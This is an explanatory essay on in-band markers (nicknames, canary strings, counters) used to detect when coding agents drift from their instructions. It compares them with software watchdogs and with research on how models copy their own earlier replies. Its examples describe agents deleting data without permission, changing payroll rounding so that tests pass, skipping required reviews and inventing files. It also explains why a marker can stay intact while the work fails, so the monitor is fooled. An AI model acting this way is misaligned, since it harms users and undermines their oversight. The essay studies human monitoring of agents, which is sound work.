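# In-band markers as monitors of context drift in conversational AI agents

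## What are in-band markers, and which failures are they meant to reveal?

An in-band marker is a small, checkable feature that a user tells an AI agent to include in its ordinary output, so that the user can notice when the agent stops following instructions. The best-known kind is a name. For example, a programmer starts a long session with a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, by giving it a few rules: call me Mr Tinkleberry in every reply, ask before deleting anything, and leave the payroll module's rounding as it is. The agent uses the name for seventy replies, then omits it from replies 71 and 72. The programmer stops the work, reasoning that an agent that has dropped the name has also dropped the other rules or soon will.

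This session is made up, but plenty of people work this way, and since 2026 some software does the watching for them.

### What the agent has to go on

A language model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Kyle (2025), in *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, calls such models stateless functions because they do not learn during use and their only information about a project is the text they receive each time. This text is called the context, and its maximum length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), is the context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the context window of the company's coding agent holds the conversation so far, the contents of files, the output of commands, and several layers of instructions.

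The harness is the program that assembles all this. It also runs the model's tools and can check what the model writes. Claude Code, for example, is a harness for Claude models.

A standing instruction is one that the user wants the agent to follow for the rest of the session, such as "ask before deleting anything". The user can type it into the chat or save it in a file that the harness loads automatically, usually CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for many other agents. Saving a rule in such a file preserves it but doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as context that the model tries to follow, with "no guarantee of strict compliance".

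When a long session outgrows the context window, the harness frees space through compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary or deletes them. Claude Code does this automatically near the limit. It then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction that the user gave only in the chat is lost unless the summary includes it.

"In-band" is a term from telephony, where some control signals travelled on the same line as the voices. A marker is in-band because the model has to produce it in the same stream of text as the work. Other checks bypass the model's output. In Claude Code, the command `/context` lists the instruction files that the harness has loaded, and a hook, a shell command that the harness runs at a fixed point, takes effect regardless of what the model does. A marker is in-band whether a person reads it at the start of a reply or a script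 searches for it.

### Four kinds of marker

- A canary phrase is a fixed phrase or name with no other purpose: "Begin every reply with 'my great chief'."
- A canary token is a unique random string, which cannot appear by chance or habit: "End every reply with 7f3k-19qz."
- A sequence counter is a number that the agent must raise by one in each reply: "Number your replies, starting from 1."
- A format invariant is a required structure, such as a heading or a data field: "Close every reply with a section called 'Files changed'."

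The "great chief" comes from SkillsIndex's *Canary Markers*, a how-to article. It also suggests a counter and, for agents that answer in the structured data format JSON, a field reading `{"_canary": "ok"}`, which a script can test for. The article counts an altered marker, such as one missing a hyphen, as a lapse. It treats skipped or repeated numbers as a sign that the agent has lost track of the running state, so a counter, unlike a fixed phrase, can be present but have the wrong value.

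Random strings have a more formal literature. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents back to the people who run them, defines a "lexical canary" as a distinctive sequence of tokens, such as a freshly generated random value, that someone injects into an agent's interaction stream and later recovers by exact or normalized matching. The paper uses canaries for attribution, but it notes a problem that also affects drift monitoring. An agent may paraphrase earlier messages when it compacts its context, and an exact match then fails. *Context Canary*, a Claude add-on listed in MCP Market's directory, does nearly the opposite, using a string to test whether information survives compaction. It sets a unique passphrase at the start of a session and has the model recall it on request after compaction. Because the passphrase appears only on request, this is close to a restatement probe,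 a side question that asks the model to repeat its instructions.

Some markers also carry information. *Context Markers*, an entry in an online collection of working patterns for AI coding, has the agent open each reply with an emoji: a clover if it has read the ground rules, or a different sign for each phase of writing and passing tests. If several sets of rules apply, the agent shows several signs in a row. The entry also suggests asking for an extra emoji whenever the user adds a crucial instruction mid-conversation, so that the instruction has its own marker.

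Practitioners disagree about how often a marker should appear. Most want it in every reply, but Kromer, in *Why My Agents Speak Latin*, prefers one that appears once or twice a session, because readers stop noticing what they see every time. Kromer also recommends, less contentiously, a marker that the model would never write by default. A closing "let me know what you think" is useless, since the agent will write it with or without the instruction.

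### Three failures

State drift is any growing gap between what the session's instructions and facts require and what the agent does. It covers at least three situations, which users of markers tend to group together as the agent "losing context". The payroll session can illustrate each of them.

Context loss is state drift that occurs because an instruction or fact is no longer in the context. Suppose the harness compacted the conversation just before reply 71, and the summary kept the task but left out the opening rules. The agent now deletes a folder of old test data without asking, because nothing in its context mentions asking anymore.

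With dilution, the instruction is still in the context but the agent follows it less often. Suppose no compaction took place, so the opening message is intact, followed by 100,000 tokens of source code and test logs. The agent asked before deleting at replies 20 and 45, but at reply 71 it deletes without asking.

Substantive drift is state drift in the content of the work, whether or not its form also changes. In this version, reply 71 begins "Done, Mr Tinkleberry", asks permission to delete one temporary file, and reports that the tests pass. The tests pass because the agent has changed the payroll module's rounding.

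Context loss and dilution are causes, while substantive drift is defined by where the damage appears, so one episode can involve both context loss and substantive drift. For example, an agent may change the rounding because compaction removed the rule against it. Separating the causes is still useful because restating a rule is an obvious remedy if the rule is gone, but a less obvious one if the model can already read it.

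These failures can be hard to tell apart from an agent's behavior alone. *Keeping Claude Code Refactors Consistent Across Long Sessions* (2025) describes a real session in which a programmer was converting dozens of files to async/await, a style of asynchronous code. Early on, the programmer stated the convention in the chat and Claude acknowledged it. Many files later, the harness compacted the context. The programmer then asked Claude to add the convention to CLAUDE.md. Claude wrote it down correctly but kept converting the remaining files in the style that the convention ruled out. The programmer had attributed this to context loss, but according to the article, the sequence of events cannot establish the cause. The summary might have omitted a detail, the instruction might never have loaded, or the model might have had the instruction in its context and not followed it.

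That session had no marker, but Kromer describes one that did. An agent named Cicero, which handled process improvements, had instructions to use an occasional Latin phrase. During one long session on a deployment process, its replies remained useful and well organized, but the Latin stopped. By the end of the job, the agent had skipped the review its instructions required, left temporary files behind and failed to commit the work to the code repository. Kromer blames dilution, arguing that a model gives less weight to its opening instructions as text accumulates, but does not mention checking whether compaction had removed them. This is a single remembered session, but it fits the pattern that users of markers expect, in which the agent drops the marker and skips steps in the same session while still writing well.

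### From forum tip to product

Early users of in-band markers checked whether a file of rules had reached the model at all, which is a simpler question than drift. In *cursorrules not reliably sent with each prompt*, a thread on the support forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a reply recommends making the model start each response with "Yes, sir." and reminding it of the rules when the words are missing. In another thread, *Composer not following .cursorrules*, a user of version 0.42.4 (autumn 2024) put the same line in the rules file and never saw the phrase, whether or not the file was attached to the conversation. A third user, in *Agent replies before reading the rules*, chose "Hello! I am Maximus Foobius, defender of the Foobar!" and found that the agent used the greeting only while the rules file was open in an editor tab, which added the file to the context.

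In late 2025, a commenter on Kyle's post about CLAUDE.md on Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site, described a friend who tells Claude always to use the name "Mr Tinkleberry". When Claude stops using it consistently, the friend concludes that Claude is no longer paying attention to the file. The marker was now being used to check whether the rules were still working hours later, rather than whether they had loaded. Another commenter compared the trick to the rock band Van Halen's contract, which banned brown M&Ms backstage. A promoter who honoured that silly clause had presumably read the serious ones. Others were scornful, and one objected that engineers ought to demand a proper readout of the system's state instead of inferring it from a nickname.

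The tip spread anyway. In April 2026, *How to Detect Claude Context Loss (The Nickname Trick)* (2026) credited Hacker News for the idea and recommended adding a single line to CLAUDE.md; its writer uses an old Twitter handle as the name. Packaged versions appeared as "skills", bundles of instructions that an agent can load when needed. *Context Canary* (juliusbrussee, 2026), which one directory first recorded on 12 June, has about 1,700 installs by that directory's count. The skill has the agent state a "canary contract" in one short message and then open every reply with the marker.

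AgentsRoom, a program for running several coding agents from one window, has this check built in. According to AgentsRoom's *Catch your AI agent before it starts hallucinating*, the program instructs every agent to write a one-line status to a file at the end of each turn. It records the status when a turn begins and reads the file again shortly after the turn ends. If the line has not changed, the program adds one to a count of missed turns, which it resets to zero when a new line appears. After two missed turns in a row, it shows a banner warning that the agent is probably drifting and offering a restart with a clean context.

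### What users claim for them

The claim is that the marker is the easiest standing instruction to keep, so an agent that is starting to lose its instructions will drop the marker first, which gives early warning that the rest may follow. In juliusbrussee's version, the canary "dies first, before the failures you actually care about". juliusbrussee argues that following the instruction takes the agent almost no effort and never gets harder, so a lapse must mean that the agent's hold on its early instructions has weakened.

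AgentsRoom's *The Canary Trick* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It argues that as the context fills, the model keeps up by dropping the least important constraints, such as a pointless greeting. It also reports that the name usually disappears one or two turns before the agent starts inventing files, APIs or decisions.

Both arguments rely on the idea of "context rot". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term to describe a model becoming less able to recall information accurately from its context as the number of tokens grows. People who use markers extend the term to include a model becoming less able to follow instructions.

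Not all sources claim that a marker gives advance warning. *How to Detect Claude Context Loss (The Nickname Trick)* says the nickname degrades "at roughly the same rate" as the instructions that matter. SkillsIndex calls the marker an early-warning system, but reasons that if the model cannot keep up a one-line ritual, the more demanding rules are almost certainly slipping "at the same time or sooner". Whether the marker gives warning depends on the order in which instructions fail, because a greeting is both easy and unimportant. If the hardest instructions fail first, the greeting should be among the last to go, and its loss would confirm damage already done. If the least important fail first, the greeting should be among the first to go, and there would be time to act.

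### False alarms, missed failures and lead time

Three terms make these claims testable. A false alarm is a lapse in the marker while the agent is still doing what its instructions require, as when the name disappears from reply 71 but the agent still asks before every deletion and doesn't change the rounding. A missed failure is an intact marker on work that has departed from its instructions, as when the agent changes the rounding but still addresses its report to Mr Tinkleberry. Lead time is the number of replies from the marker's first lapse, in reply *m*, to the first instruction broken in the work, in reply *w*, or *w* − *m*. AgentsRoom's claim implies a lead time of one or two replies, the nickname article's implies about zero, and SkillsIndex's reasoning implies zero or less.

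Users acknowledge that markers can both raise false alarms and miss failures. A participant in the Cursor forum thread *Rules not automatically picked up* suspected that the editor's hidden prompt told the model not to acknowledge the rules file. If so, an emoji required at the start of each reply would never appear, even with the rules loaded. A Hacker News commenter gave the example of a bus driver whom a passenger tells to smile. The driving matters more, and a driver who stops smiling may still be driving well. On missed failures, SkillsIndex warns that some models "will dutifully keep the marker while still degrading on harder instructions", and advises occasionally spot-checking the work itself.

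AgentsRoom uses a two-turn rule to avoid false alarms, because an agent that only reads a file and answers briefly may have no reason to change its status line. However, the rule delays the warning. If the first missed status comes in turn *m*, the banner appears only after turn *m* + 1. AgentsRoom says the inventions begin a turn or two after the first lapse, so the user gets the warning either one turn before the first invented file or just after the turn that contains it.

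## How do software watchdogs tell a working system from one that only looks alive?

AgentsRoom's status-file check is a form of watchdog, a separate component that acts when a system stops giving the expected sign of correct operation. Long before AI agents existed, engineers were putting watchdogs in deep space probes and other devices that nobody can reach to restart. They have found many ways a system can keep giving the sign after the important part has stopped.

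### Timers, windows and questions

The simplest watchdog is a countdown timer. *Comprehensive and Efficient Runtime Checking in System Software through Watchdogs* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2019) describes a counter that runs down from a starting value and resets the processor if it reaches zero. To prevent a reset, the software must regularly restart the count, or "kick" the watchdog, typically by writing to a control port.

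Suppose a small computer controls an engine's throttle, the valve that lets in air. Every 10 milliseconds, its program reads the accelerator pedal, checks that the pedal's two sensors agree, calculates how far to open the throttle, moves the valve and kicks the watchdog. Each kick restarts a 100-millisecond countdown. If the program hangs while reading the pedal, the kicks stop, and the watchdog restarts the computer when the countdown ends.

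A countdown watchdog catches a crash or a hang, but it misses any fault that leaves the program still sending kicks, the signals that reset the countdown. One such fault is a calculation error that opens the throttle wide when nobody is touching the pedal. The watchdog documentation for CentOS, a Linux distribution, divides faults into temporal ones, such as a missed deadline, and logical ones, such as an incorrect result. A countdown detects only the temporal faults that make the kick late.

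A windowed watchdog also treats an early kick as a fault. If the window in the throttle example runs from 8 to 12 milliseconds after the last kick, a kick at 3 milliseconds causes a reset. This catches a program stuck in a tiny loop that contains the kick, or one that finishes early because it skips most of its work, but not one that kicks on time while doing the wrong work.

A question-and-answer watchdog, usually a separate chip, sends the program a number, and the program has to compute the matching reply and return it in time. The number changes, so a program that keeps sending the same reply soon fails. Designers can make the test harder by building the reply from pieces that different parts of the program contribute as they run. If a sensor check never runs, for example, its piece is missing and the reply is wrong. But if one small routine computes the whole reply, a correct reply shows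 only that this routine works, and the rest of the program may have stopped.

### Checkpoints in the right order

Carmakers have standardized a more detailed kind of supervision through AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that publishes a common software architecture for vehicles. In its *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2021), the supervised parts of a program report to a central manager when they reach marked points in their code, called checkpoints. The manager can apply three tests to these reports.

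Alive supervision counts how often a task reaches a checkpoint. A throttle task, for example, should reach its checkpoint about ten times every 100 milliseconds, so a count of zero means it has stopped and a count of fifty means it is running out of control. The count alone doesn't show how long each step took or whether the steps happened in the right order.

Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints. If reading the pedal and moving the valve should take between 2 and 6 milliseconds, a run of 1 or 9 milliseconds is a fault. If the manager compares the times only when the task reaches the second checkpoint, deadline supervision will miss a task that stops between the two, but alive supervision will catch it.

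Logical supervision checks the order in which a program's steps run. The designer lists the permitted sequences, for example "read pedal, compare sensors, calculate, move valve", and the manager reports a fault if the program jumps from reading the pedal straight to moving the valve. Without this check, the jump could easily go unnoticed because the task would still run at its usual rate. According to the change history in AUTOSAR's 2020 edition, a September 2010 release added logical supervision, deadline supervision and support for windowed watchdogs.

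Even together, the three checks do not test whether the program's output is correct. Reaching a checkpoint proves only that the program got to that line of code, and it can do so on time and in order after computing the wrong throttle angle.

### Counters, checksums and stack canaries

Software in a car must also detect whether messages between the car's parts have arrived intact. AUTOSAR's end-to-end protection adds a few fields to each message for the receiver to check. One of these fields is a counter, similar to the sequence counters that people ask AI agents to include in their replies.

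- A message counter goes up by one each time. If the receiver gets message 7 twice, something has repeated it, and if 9 follows 7, then 8 is lost. Counters eventually start again from zero, so one with 16 values looks correct after the loss of exactly 16 messages in a row. A counter also can't reveal that messages have stopped altogether, which requires a time limit.
- A checksum is a short number calculated from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch means that the contents changed on the way. An eight-bit checksum has 256 possible values, so roughly one randomly scrambled message in 256 will pass.
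- A data ID identifies the kind of message, so that the receiver can reject one meant for another part of the car.

The faults AUTOSAR lists for this protection include repetition, loss, delay, insertion, corruption, wrong order, wrong address and masquerading, in which a receiver accepts a message that is not authentic. *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011) notes that the specification describes the protection mechanisms in detail but gives only limited insight into their fault coverage.

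All these checks detect faults in how messages are transmitted. Suppose a pedal sensor freezes at 20% while the unit that sends its readings keeps working. The engine computer then receives messages with correct counters, checksums and IDs, all reporting 20% whatever the driver's foot is doing.

The software canary comes from computer security. When a C program calls a function, it stores in memory a return address, which marks where in the code to continue afterwards. Many C programs copy input into a fixed-size area of memory, called a buffer, without checking the input's length. An attacker can send enough input to overflow the buffer and overwrite the return address, redirecting the program to the attacker's own code.

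Cowan, Pu and colleagues, in *StackGuard* (1998), changed a compiler so that each function places a "canary word" next to its return address, checks the word before returning, and halts the program if the word has changed. The method relies on the return address being intact if and only if the canary is. This is nearly true for a buffer overflow, which writes bytes one after another and so can hardly reach the address without overwriting the canary, but it isn't true in general. The program picks its canary words at random when it starts, because an attacker who knew the word could write it back.

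They tried the canary on eight programs with known attacks, all of which gave the attacker control of a shell (a command prompt) when the programs had no protection. With the canary, all eight attacks failed at first. Two of them, on SuperProbe and Perl, targeted data that the canary does not protect and failed only because the canaries had shifted the layout of memory. Both succeeded once they were adjusted for the new layout. Newsham (1997) had already objected, in a reply on the Bugtraq security mailing list, that the method protects only the return address, so an attacker can overwrite other variables and leave the canary untouched.

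The canary made a test compilation take only about 7% longer, though. Cowan and colleagues also built a version that blocks writes to the return address directly. It stopped the SuperProbe attack but made the compilation take at least three times as long.

### A watchdog kicked by a clock: *Bookout v. Toyota*

The classic mistake in watchdog design is to let a timer do the kicking. Most control computers have a hardware timer that interrupts the processor at fixed intervals, whatever the processor is doing, and runs a short piece of code known as an interrupt handler. It is a tempting place for the kick because it runs so regularly. Here is what happens in the throttle example if the programmer puts the kick there:

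1. The timer fires, and the handler updates the clock and kicks the watchdog.
2. The operating system chooses which task to run next.
3. The throttle task has died, so the operating system runs the other tasks instead.
4. The timer fires again, and the handler kicks the watchdog again.

The throttle stays where the dead task left it, and the watchdog timer never expires. Because the handler does not depend on the throttle task, the watchdog will still catch a processor that has stopped completely, but it will miss the failure of that task.

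According to expert testimony in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a 2013 trial in Oklahoma, Toyota had made this mistake. In 2007, the driver of a 2005 Camry left a freeway, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. The driver was seriously injured and a passenger died. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist, testified for the plaintiffs that the driver had not done so and that a software malfunction had caused the crash, as Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) recounts.

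Barr's theory was that a critical task in the engine software, referred to in court as "Task X", had died. *Toyota's killer firmware*, an article in the electronics magazine EDN, explains why nothing might have responded. The system had five fail-safe modes, from limiting the engine's power to shutting it off, but a single task handled all of them. The watchdog would not have detected the task's death, because a timer-tick handler alone could keep resetting it. Even if the processor became so overloaded that the handler failed to reset the watchdog, the malfunction could continue for up to 1.5 seconds before a reset, during which a car at 60 miles an hour travels 132 feet.

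EDN recommends that every active task check in with the watchdog. A common way to do this is to give each task a flag, which it sets when it finishes a round of work. A supervising routine kicks the watchdog only if all the flags are set, and then clears them. If a task such as throttle control dies, its flag stays unset, the kicks stop and the watchdog restarts the computer. Lou and colleagues add that the software should run sanity checks before each kick, for instance on memory use and the state of the mechanical parts.

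NASA had studied the same model's software before the trial, at the request of the US road safety regulator. From April to August 2010, its engineers analyzed the source code of the four-cylinder 2005 Camry with several automated tools, and also built models of the software to test. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reported that, "with the tools utilized" in the study, the engineers found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the only known causes were mechanical, with pedals either sticking or getting trapped.

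NASA's software appendix also describes a watchdog subsystem with its own processor, which monitors the main engine computer. A separate processor does not by itself solve the problem Barr raised. If a timer handler sends the main computer's sign of life, the watchdog will keep receiving it just as regularly after a task has died.

Barr did not think NASA had cleared the software. In a text that Benjaminson (2014) reposted, he writes that NASA had only failed to find the specific defect, and that the Barr Group then found it. The plaintiffs also had physical evidence. Koopman (2014), their other software expert, lists 150 feet of skid marks, which implied that the throttle was open while the driver was braking. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, reported that the jury found against the company and that the parties then settled.

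After the verdict, a critical review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) disputed the testimony about Task X, though its author disclosed that several carmakers had since hired the author's company. Nobody can settle the question from the car's records because, according to NASA, there was no way to capture the state of the software before such an event. So it remains uncertain whether a task died in that Camry. The objection to the watchdog is stronger, because a timer handler would have kept kicking it whether the task was alive or dead.

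### Partial failure in large systems

Software on servers has a similar weakness. Many online services rely on heartbeats, which are messages a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Heartbeats can detect an outright crash, but they work badly when one part of the program fails and the part that sends them keeps running.

Peng Huang and colleagues named this problem "gray failure" in a 2017 paper on cloud systems. In a later seminar abstract, Huang argues that its key feature is "differential observability", meaning that whether a system appears healthy depends on the observer. Users may find the system broken while its failure detector reports that it is healthy.

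ZooKeeper, a program that groups of servers use to coordinate their work, lets an operator check a server by sending the command "ruok", to which the server replies "imok". The main example in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) is an outage in which the lead server kept answering "imok" and serving requests to read data, while every request to write data timed out. A network fault had blocked one operation while it held a lock, and all the writes were waiting behind it. The heartbeats showed the server as healthy throughout. According to ZooKeeper's documentation, "imok" shows that the server process is active, but not necessarily that the server has joined the group it is supposed to work with.

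Lou and colleagues collected 100 partial failures from the bug records of five widely used systems. In 48 of them, some function got stuck, and in 17 it became very slow. In another 13, a module became what they call a "zombie", still there but no longer doing its job predictably. Fifteen failures were silent, meaning the software lost or corrupted data or gave wrong results without reporting an error. Developers took a median of six days and five hours to diagnose a failure. More recent work suggests that many of these bugs remain. The testing tool in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024) found 20 new ones in six systems that had already been tested extensively.

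Lou and colleagues (2019) argue that a poorly designed watchdog creates a "false sense of health" because its checks have too little to do with the program's normal work. They propose a watchdog that imitates that work. If the program writes records to disk, the watchdog also writes one, using the same code and current data from the program. Whatever blocks the program should then block the watchdog's check too.

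Writing such checks by hand is slow, so a tool called OmegaGen generates them. It scans a program's source code for parts that run continuously and picks out the operations most likely to fail in real use, such as disk writes, network calls and waiting for locks. It copies these into small checkers that run alongside the program. It also adds hooks that pass the program's current data to the checkers, and redirects the checkers' writes to test files so that the writes do no damage. By default, a checker that takes longer than four seconds counts as stuck.

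For the 2020 paper, they reproduced 22 real partial failures in six large systems, which took about a week per failure, and compared the generated watchdogs with other detectors. The results varied widely:

| Detector | What it checks | Failures detected, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in heartbeat | Whether the process responds | 0 |
| Probe | Whether internal functions handle made-up requests | 3 |
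| Client observer | Whether the program's clients get proper responses | 7 |
| Resource monitor | Memory, disk and number of active threads | 9 |
| Signal monitor | Error logs and reported health measurements | 11 |
| Imitating watchdog | Copies of the program's own risky operations | 20 |

The imitating watchdogs took a median of 4.2 seconds to detect a failure, though they took around 40 seconds to detect each of three gradual slowdowns. In 18 cases, they showed roughly where in the code the fault lay. They also found a new bug that occasionally made the latest version of ZooKeeper hang while its administration tool still showed the lead server as working.

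The imitating watchdogs missed two of the 22 failures. In one, a server kept trying to reach a machine whose address it could not look up. The faulty step mostly created a data structure in memory, an operation OmegaGen had not classed as risky, so no checker imitated it. The signal monitor caught both missed failures within about a second, so running it alongside the imitating watchdogs would have covered all 22, but with more false alarms.

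The imitating watchdogs raised no false alarms in 12 hours of normal operation. Under heavy load, up to about 1% of their checks raised one, but repeating a failed check before reporting it brought this below 0.1%. With a time limit of 100 milliseconds instead of four seconds, a watchdog caught the ZooKeeper hang in half a second, but it also raised six false alarms in five minutes. AgentsRoom faces the same trade-off between speed and false alarms when it waits for a second missed status before showing its banner.

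The main weakness of imitating checkers is silent errors, in which an operation finishes normally but produces the wrong result. A checker can detect an operation that hangs or reports an error, but to detect a silent error it needs the correct result for comparison. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their watchdogs are ineffective against silent errors, and Lou's later dissertation presents a separate tool for silent failures that uses records of past ones.

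### When is a sign of life evidence?

How much a sign of life shows can be put as a ratio:

P(sign appears | the function works) / P(sign appears | the function has failed)

In the timer example, the kick almost always arrives whether the throttle task is working or dead, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1 and the kick is almost no evidence that the task is alive. A missed kick would still be strong evidence of some fault, because a healthy computer almost never misses one.

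OmegaGen's watchdogs almost never raise an alarm when a system is healthy under normal load, and they raised none in 2 of the 22 failures tested. The absence of an alarm is therefore about 11 times as likely in a healthy system as in a failed one. For the built-in heartbeats, which continued in all 22 failures, the ratio is 1. These figures apply only to failures like those tested, and the ratio for silent errors would be much closer to 1.

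A sign of life, such as a watchdog kick or a name at the top of an agent's reply, is evidence that a function works only if the system needs that function to produce the sign. A timer handler can kick a watchdog even when the throttle task isn't running, but a flag that the task sets at the end of its work is set only if the task has run. Even the flag doesn't show whether the throttle angle was right.

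## How does a model produce a marker, and what does its presence prove?

In the first reply of the payroll session, the agent depends on its instruction to produce the marker, because nothing else in the context would lead a model to call anyone Mr Tinkleberry. By the end, the context also contains 70 replies that use the name, and the model could be copying it from those.

When the context contains both the instruction and earlier replies that followed it, either could lead the model to produce the marker, so a reader can't tell which one the model used. This makes markers better suited to their original use, checking that a rules file has loaded, than to their current use, monitoring context drift. A strange greeting in the first reply shows that the file loaded, but the same greeting seventy replies later is much weaker evidence that the rules still have any effect.

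### How copying works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text in its context, including everything it has written so far, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

Some of these, known as induction heads, continue sequences that have occurred before. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then comes up again, an induction head predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains how two layers of attention do this:

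1. When the model first reads B, a head in one layer adds a record of the previous token, A, to the information at B's position.
2. When A comes up again, a head in a later layer finds the position that has a record of A and raises the probability of the token there, which is B.

For the payroll agent, "Mr" is A and "Tinkleberry" is B (treating each as one token). The same mechanism can start the greeting. Harnesses mark the start of each agent turn with a fixed sign, and if the agent always opens with the name, that sign predicts "Mr".

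This simple account comes mostly from small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports signs that GPT-2 also has a second kind of induction head, which relies on token positions, and larger models probably combine several mechanisms. Still, the effect on a fixed phrase is easy to observe. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), researchers gave models worked math problems that each included "Let's think step by step". The examples made the models more likely to write the phrase, but the increase nearly vanished when the researchers masked a pair of slashes that appeared in every example, so the slashes were apparently the cue. A marker that always starts a reply has an equally regular cue.

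### How strongly do models continue their own patterns?

Language models are useful partly because they can learn from examples in the prompt. But an agent's own past replies can also act as examples, whether or not they were good.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied attention in agents that explored mazes, shopped on simulated websites and played games. As a session grew, the models attended steadily more to their earlier replies, while their attention to the user's messages stayed about level. Their attention also depended on position. When generating the tenth token of a new reply, for example, they attended heavily to tokens near the tenth position of earlier replies. If that attention drives copying, a marker that always appears in the same place is about the easiest thing to copy.

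However, attention is an uncertain guide to influence. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found that in a small trained model, much of the attention went to tokens that carried no information specific to the prompt. Behavior is better evidence, as in a real conversation described by Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* The user asked for code based on UMAP, a method of mapping data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried a UMAP setting from its old reply into the new code, which caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed from the context. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models' final answers resembled their previous replies to about the same degree whether the earlier conversation was of high or low quality.

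*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested whether models follow an instruction when earlier replies in the conversation contradict it. The user tells the model to behave in one way, such as always giving a particular token or answering in a particular language, but the conversation includes prewritten replies, presented as the model's own, that do something else. Across 13 models, 16 instructions and up to 50 turns, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% for one model, which nearly always followed the pattern of earlier replies instead, to 99% for another. A model's general capability was largely unrelated to its score. Copying is easier in a marker session, because the pattern doesn't conflict with an instruction.

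### If the instruction disappears and the replies remain

Suppose that just before reply 71, the harness deletes the programmer's opening message and the first 60 replies, without writing a summary. Replies 61 to 70 remain, and all ten use the name Mr Tinkleberry. The agent can no longer read any of its three opening rules.

Those ten replies preserve the name far better than they preserve the other rules. In them, the agent may have asked before deleting something once or twice, which leaves few examples to copy. They contain no example of the rule about the payroll module's rounding, because the agent obeyed it by leaving the rounding alone. If copying is strong, the name should therefore outlast the rules it is meant to protect. For this kind of context loss, that would be the opposite of juliusbrussee's claim that the canary "dies first".

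The ratio used for watchdogs applies here as well:

P(name appears | instruction in the context) / P(name appears | instruction gone, ten marked replies left)

Suppose the model always uses the name when it can read the instruction. If it also copies the name 95% of the time when the instruction is gone, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and seeing the name is almost no evidence that the instruction is there. If it copies the name only 10% of the time, the ratio is 10, and the name is fairly good evidence.

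None of the experiments below deletes a marker's instruction and leaves a run of marked replies behind, but three come close.

Wan and colleagues tested whether a model keeps repeating a pattern after the original example has left its context. They started an agent at a fixed point in a maze with four moves already in its history, which formed either a sensible route or a useless loop of right, left, right, left. The agent could see only its last six moves, so the planted moves were out of view after it had made six of its own. It kept looping anyway, because it had filled the window with its own copies of the loop. Over 64 runs of up to 60 moves, agents that began with the loop scored 3.1. When the researchers instead let the history grow to twelve moves and then cut it back to one, the score was 32.8. A single move can't show a loop, so the cut broke the pattern. The experiment shows that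 a model can keep a pattern going from its own output alone, although it involved moves rather than phrases and nobody had instructed the agent to loop.

Xiang studied which features of a prompt can still be detected in the text that follows it. Two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m, each wrote 32 continuations of every prompt, and a simple classifier predicted which of two prompts had produced a short stretch of that text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect differences in detail, wording or genre, but it could still identify the prompt's language about 81% of the time for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, compared with 50% for guessing.

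To test whether the models were still drawing on the prompt, Xiang also placed the same human-written text after two different prompts and compared the models' internal states. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.6, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt, so ten times as much text left about a quarter of the difference. Xiang concludes that the prompt sets the language of the first few words, and each later word follows from the text so far. This copying route wasn't perfectly reliable, since between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 continuations changed language along the way. The prompt also remained in the context throughout, so the experiment shows its influence fading but doesn't show what happens after the prompt is deleted.

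The third piece of evidence points the other way. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested how coding agents respond when someone edits the instructions in a skill. In 28 of the tests, the token that a new rule required already appeared elsewhere in the context, yet adding the rule still raised compliance by an average of 31 percentage points across four open models. Compliance can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 69% without the rule, and the ratio of compliance with the rule to compliance without it was at least 1/0.69, or about 1.45. In those tests, seeing the required token was therefore at least modest evidence that the rule was there. But a token that happens to appear in the context is a much weaker prompt to copy than ten consecutive replies with the same opening.

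The copying rate probably varies between models as widely as Camassa and Shiller's scores do. Anyone who relies on a marker can measure the rate for their own model by taking a copy of a long session, deleting the marker's instruction but leaving the marked replies, and checking whether the next reply has the marker. The opposite test is to keep the instruction and blank out the replies. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced old replies with a placeholder to see how much models depended on them.

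If the model is only copying its earlier replies, one reply without the marker makes the next more likely to lack it too. The marker is more likely to return if the model can still read and follow the instruction. A second miss in a row may therefore add less evidence than it seems to, which matters for a rule like AgentsRoom's that waits for two.

### Phrases and random strings

A model may write "Yes, sir" by default, or copy a name from a file or from the user's latest message. But if it writes "7f3k-19qz", that string is almost certainly in its context, because there are 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, strings of eight lowercase letters and digits.

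The string's presence doesn't show where the model copied it from. The source could be the instruction, reply 70, or a compaction summary that mentions only the string. A random string is no better than "my great chief" in this respect. It may be a little worse as an alarm, because a model that has lost the instruction might noticeably vary a phrase but has no reason to do anything with a meaningless string except copy it exactly or leave it out.

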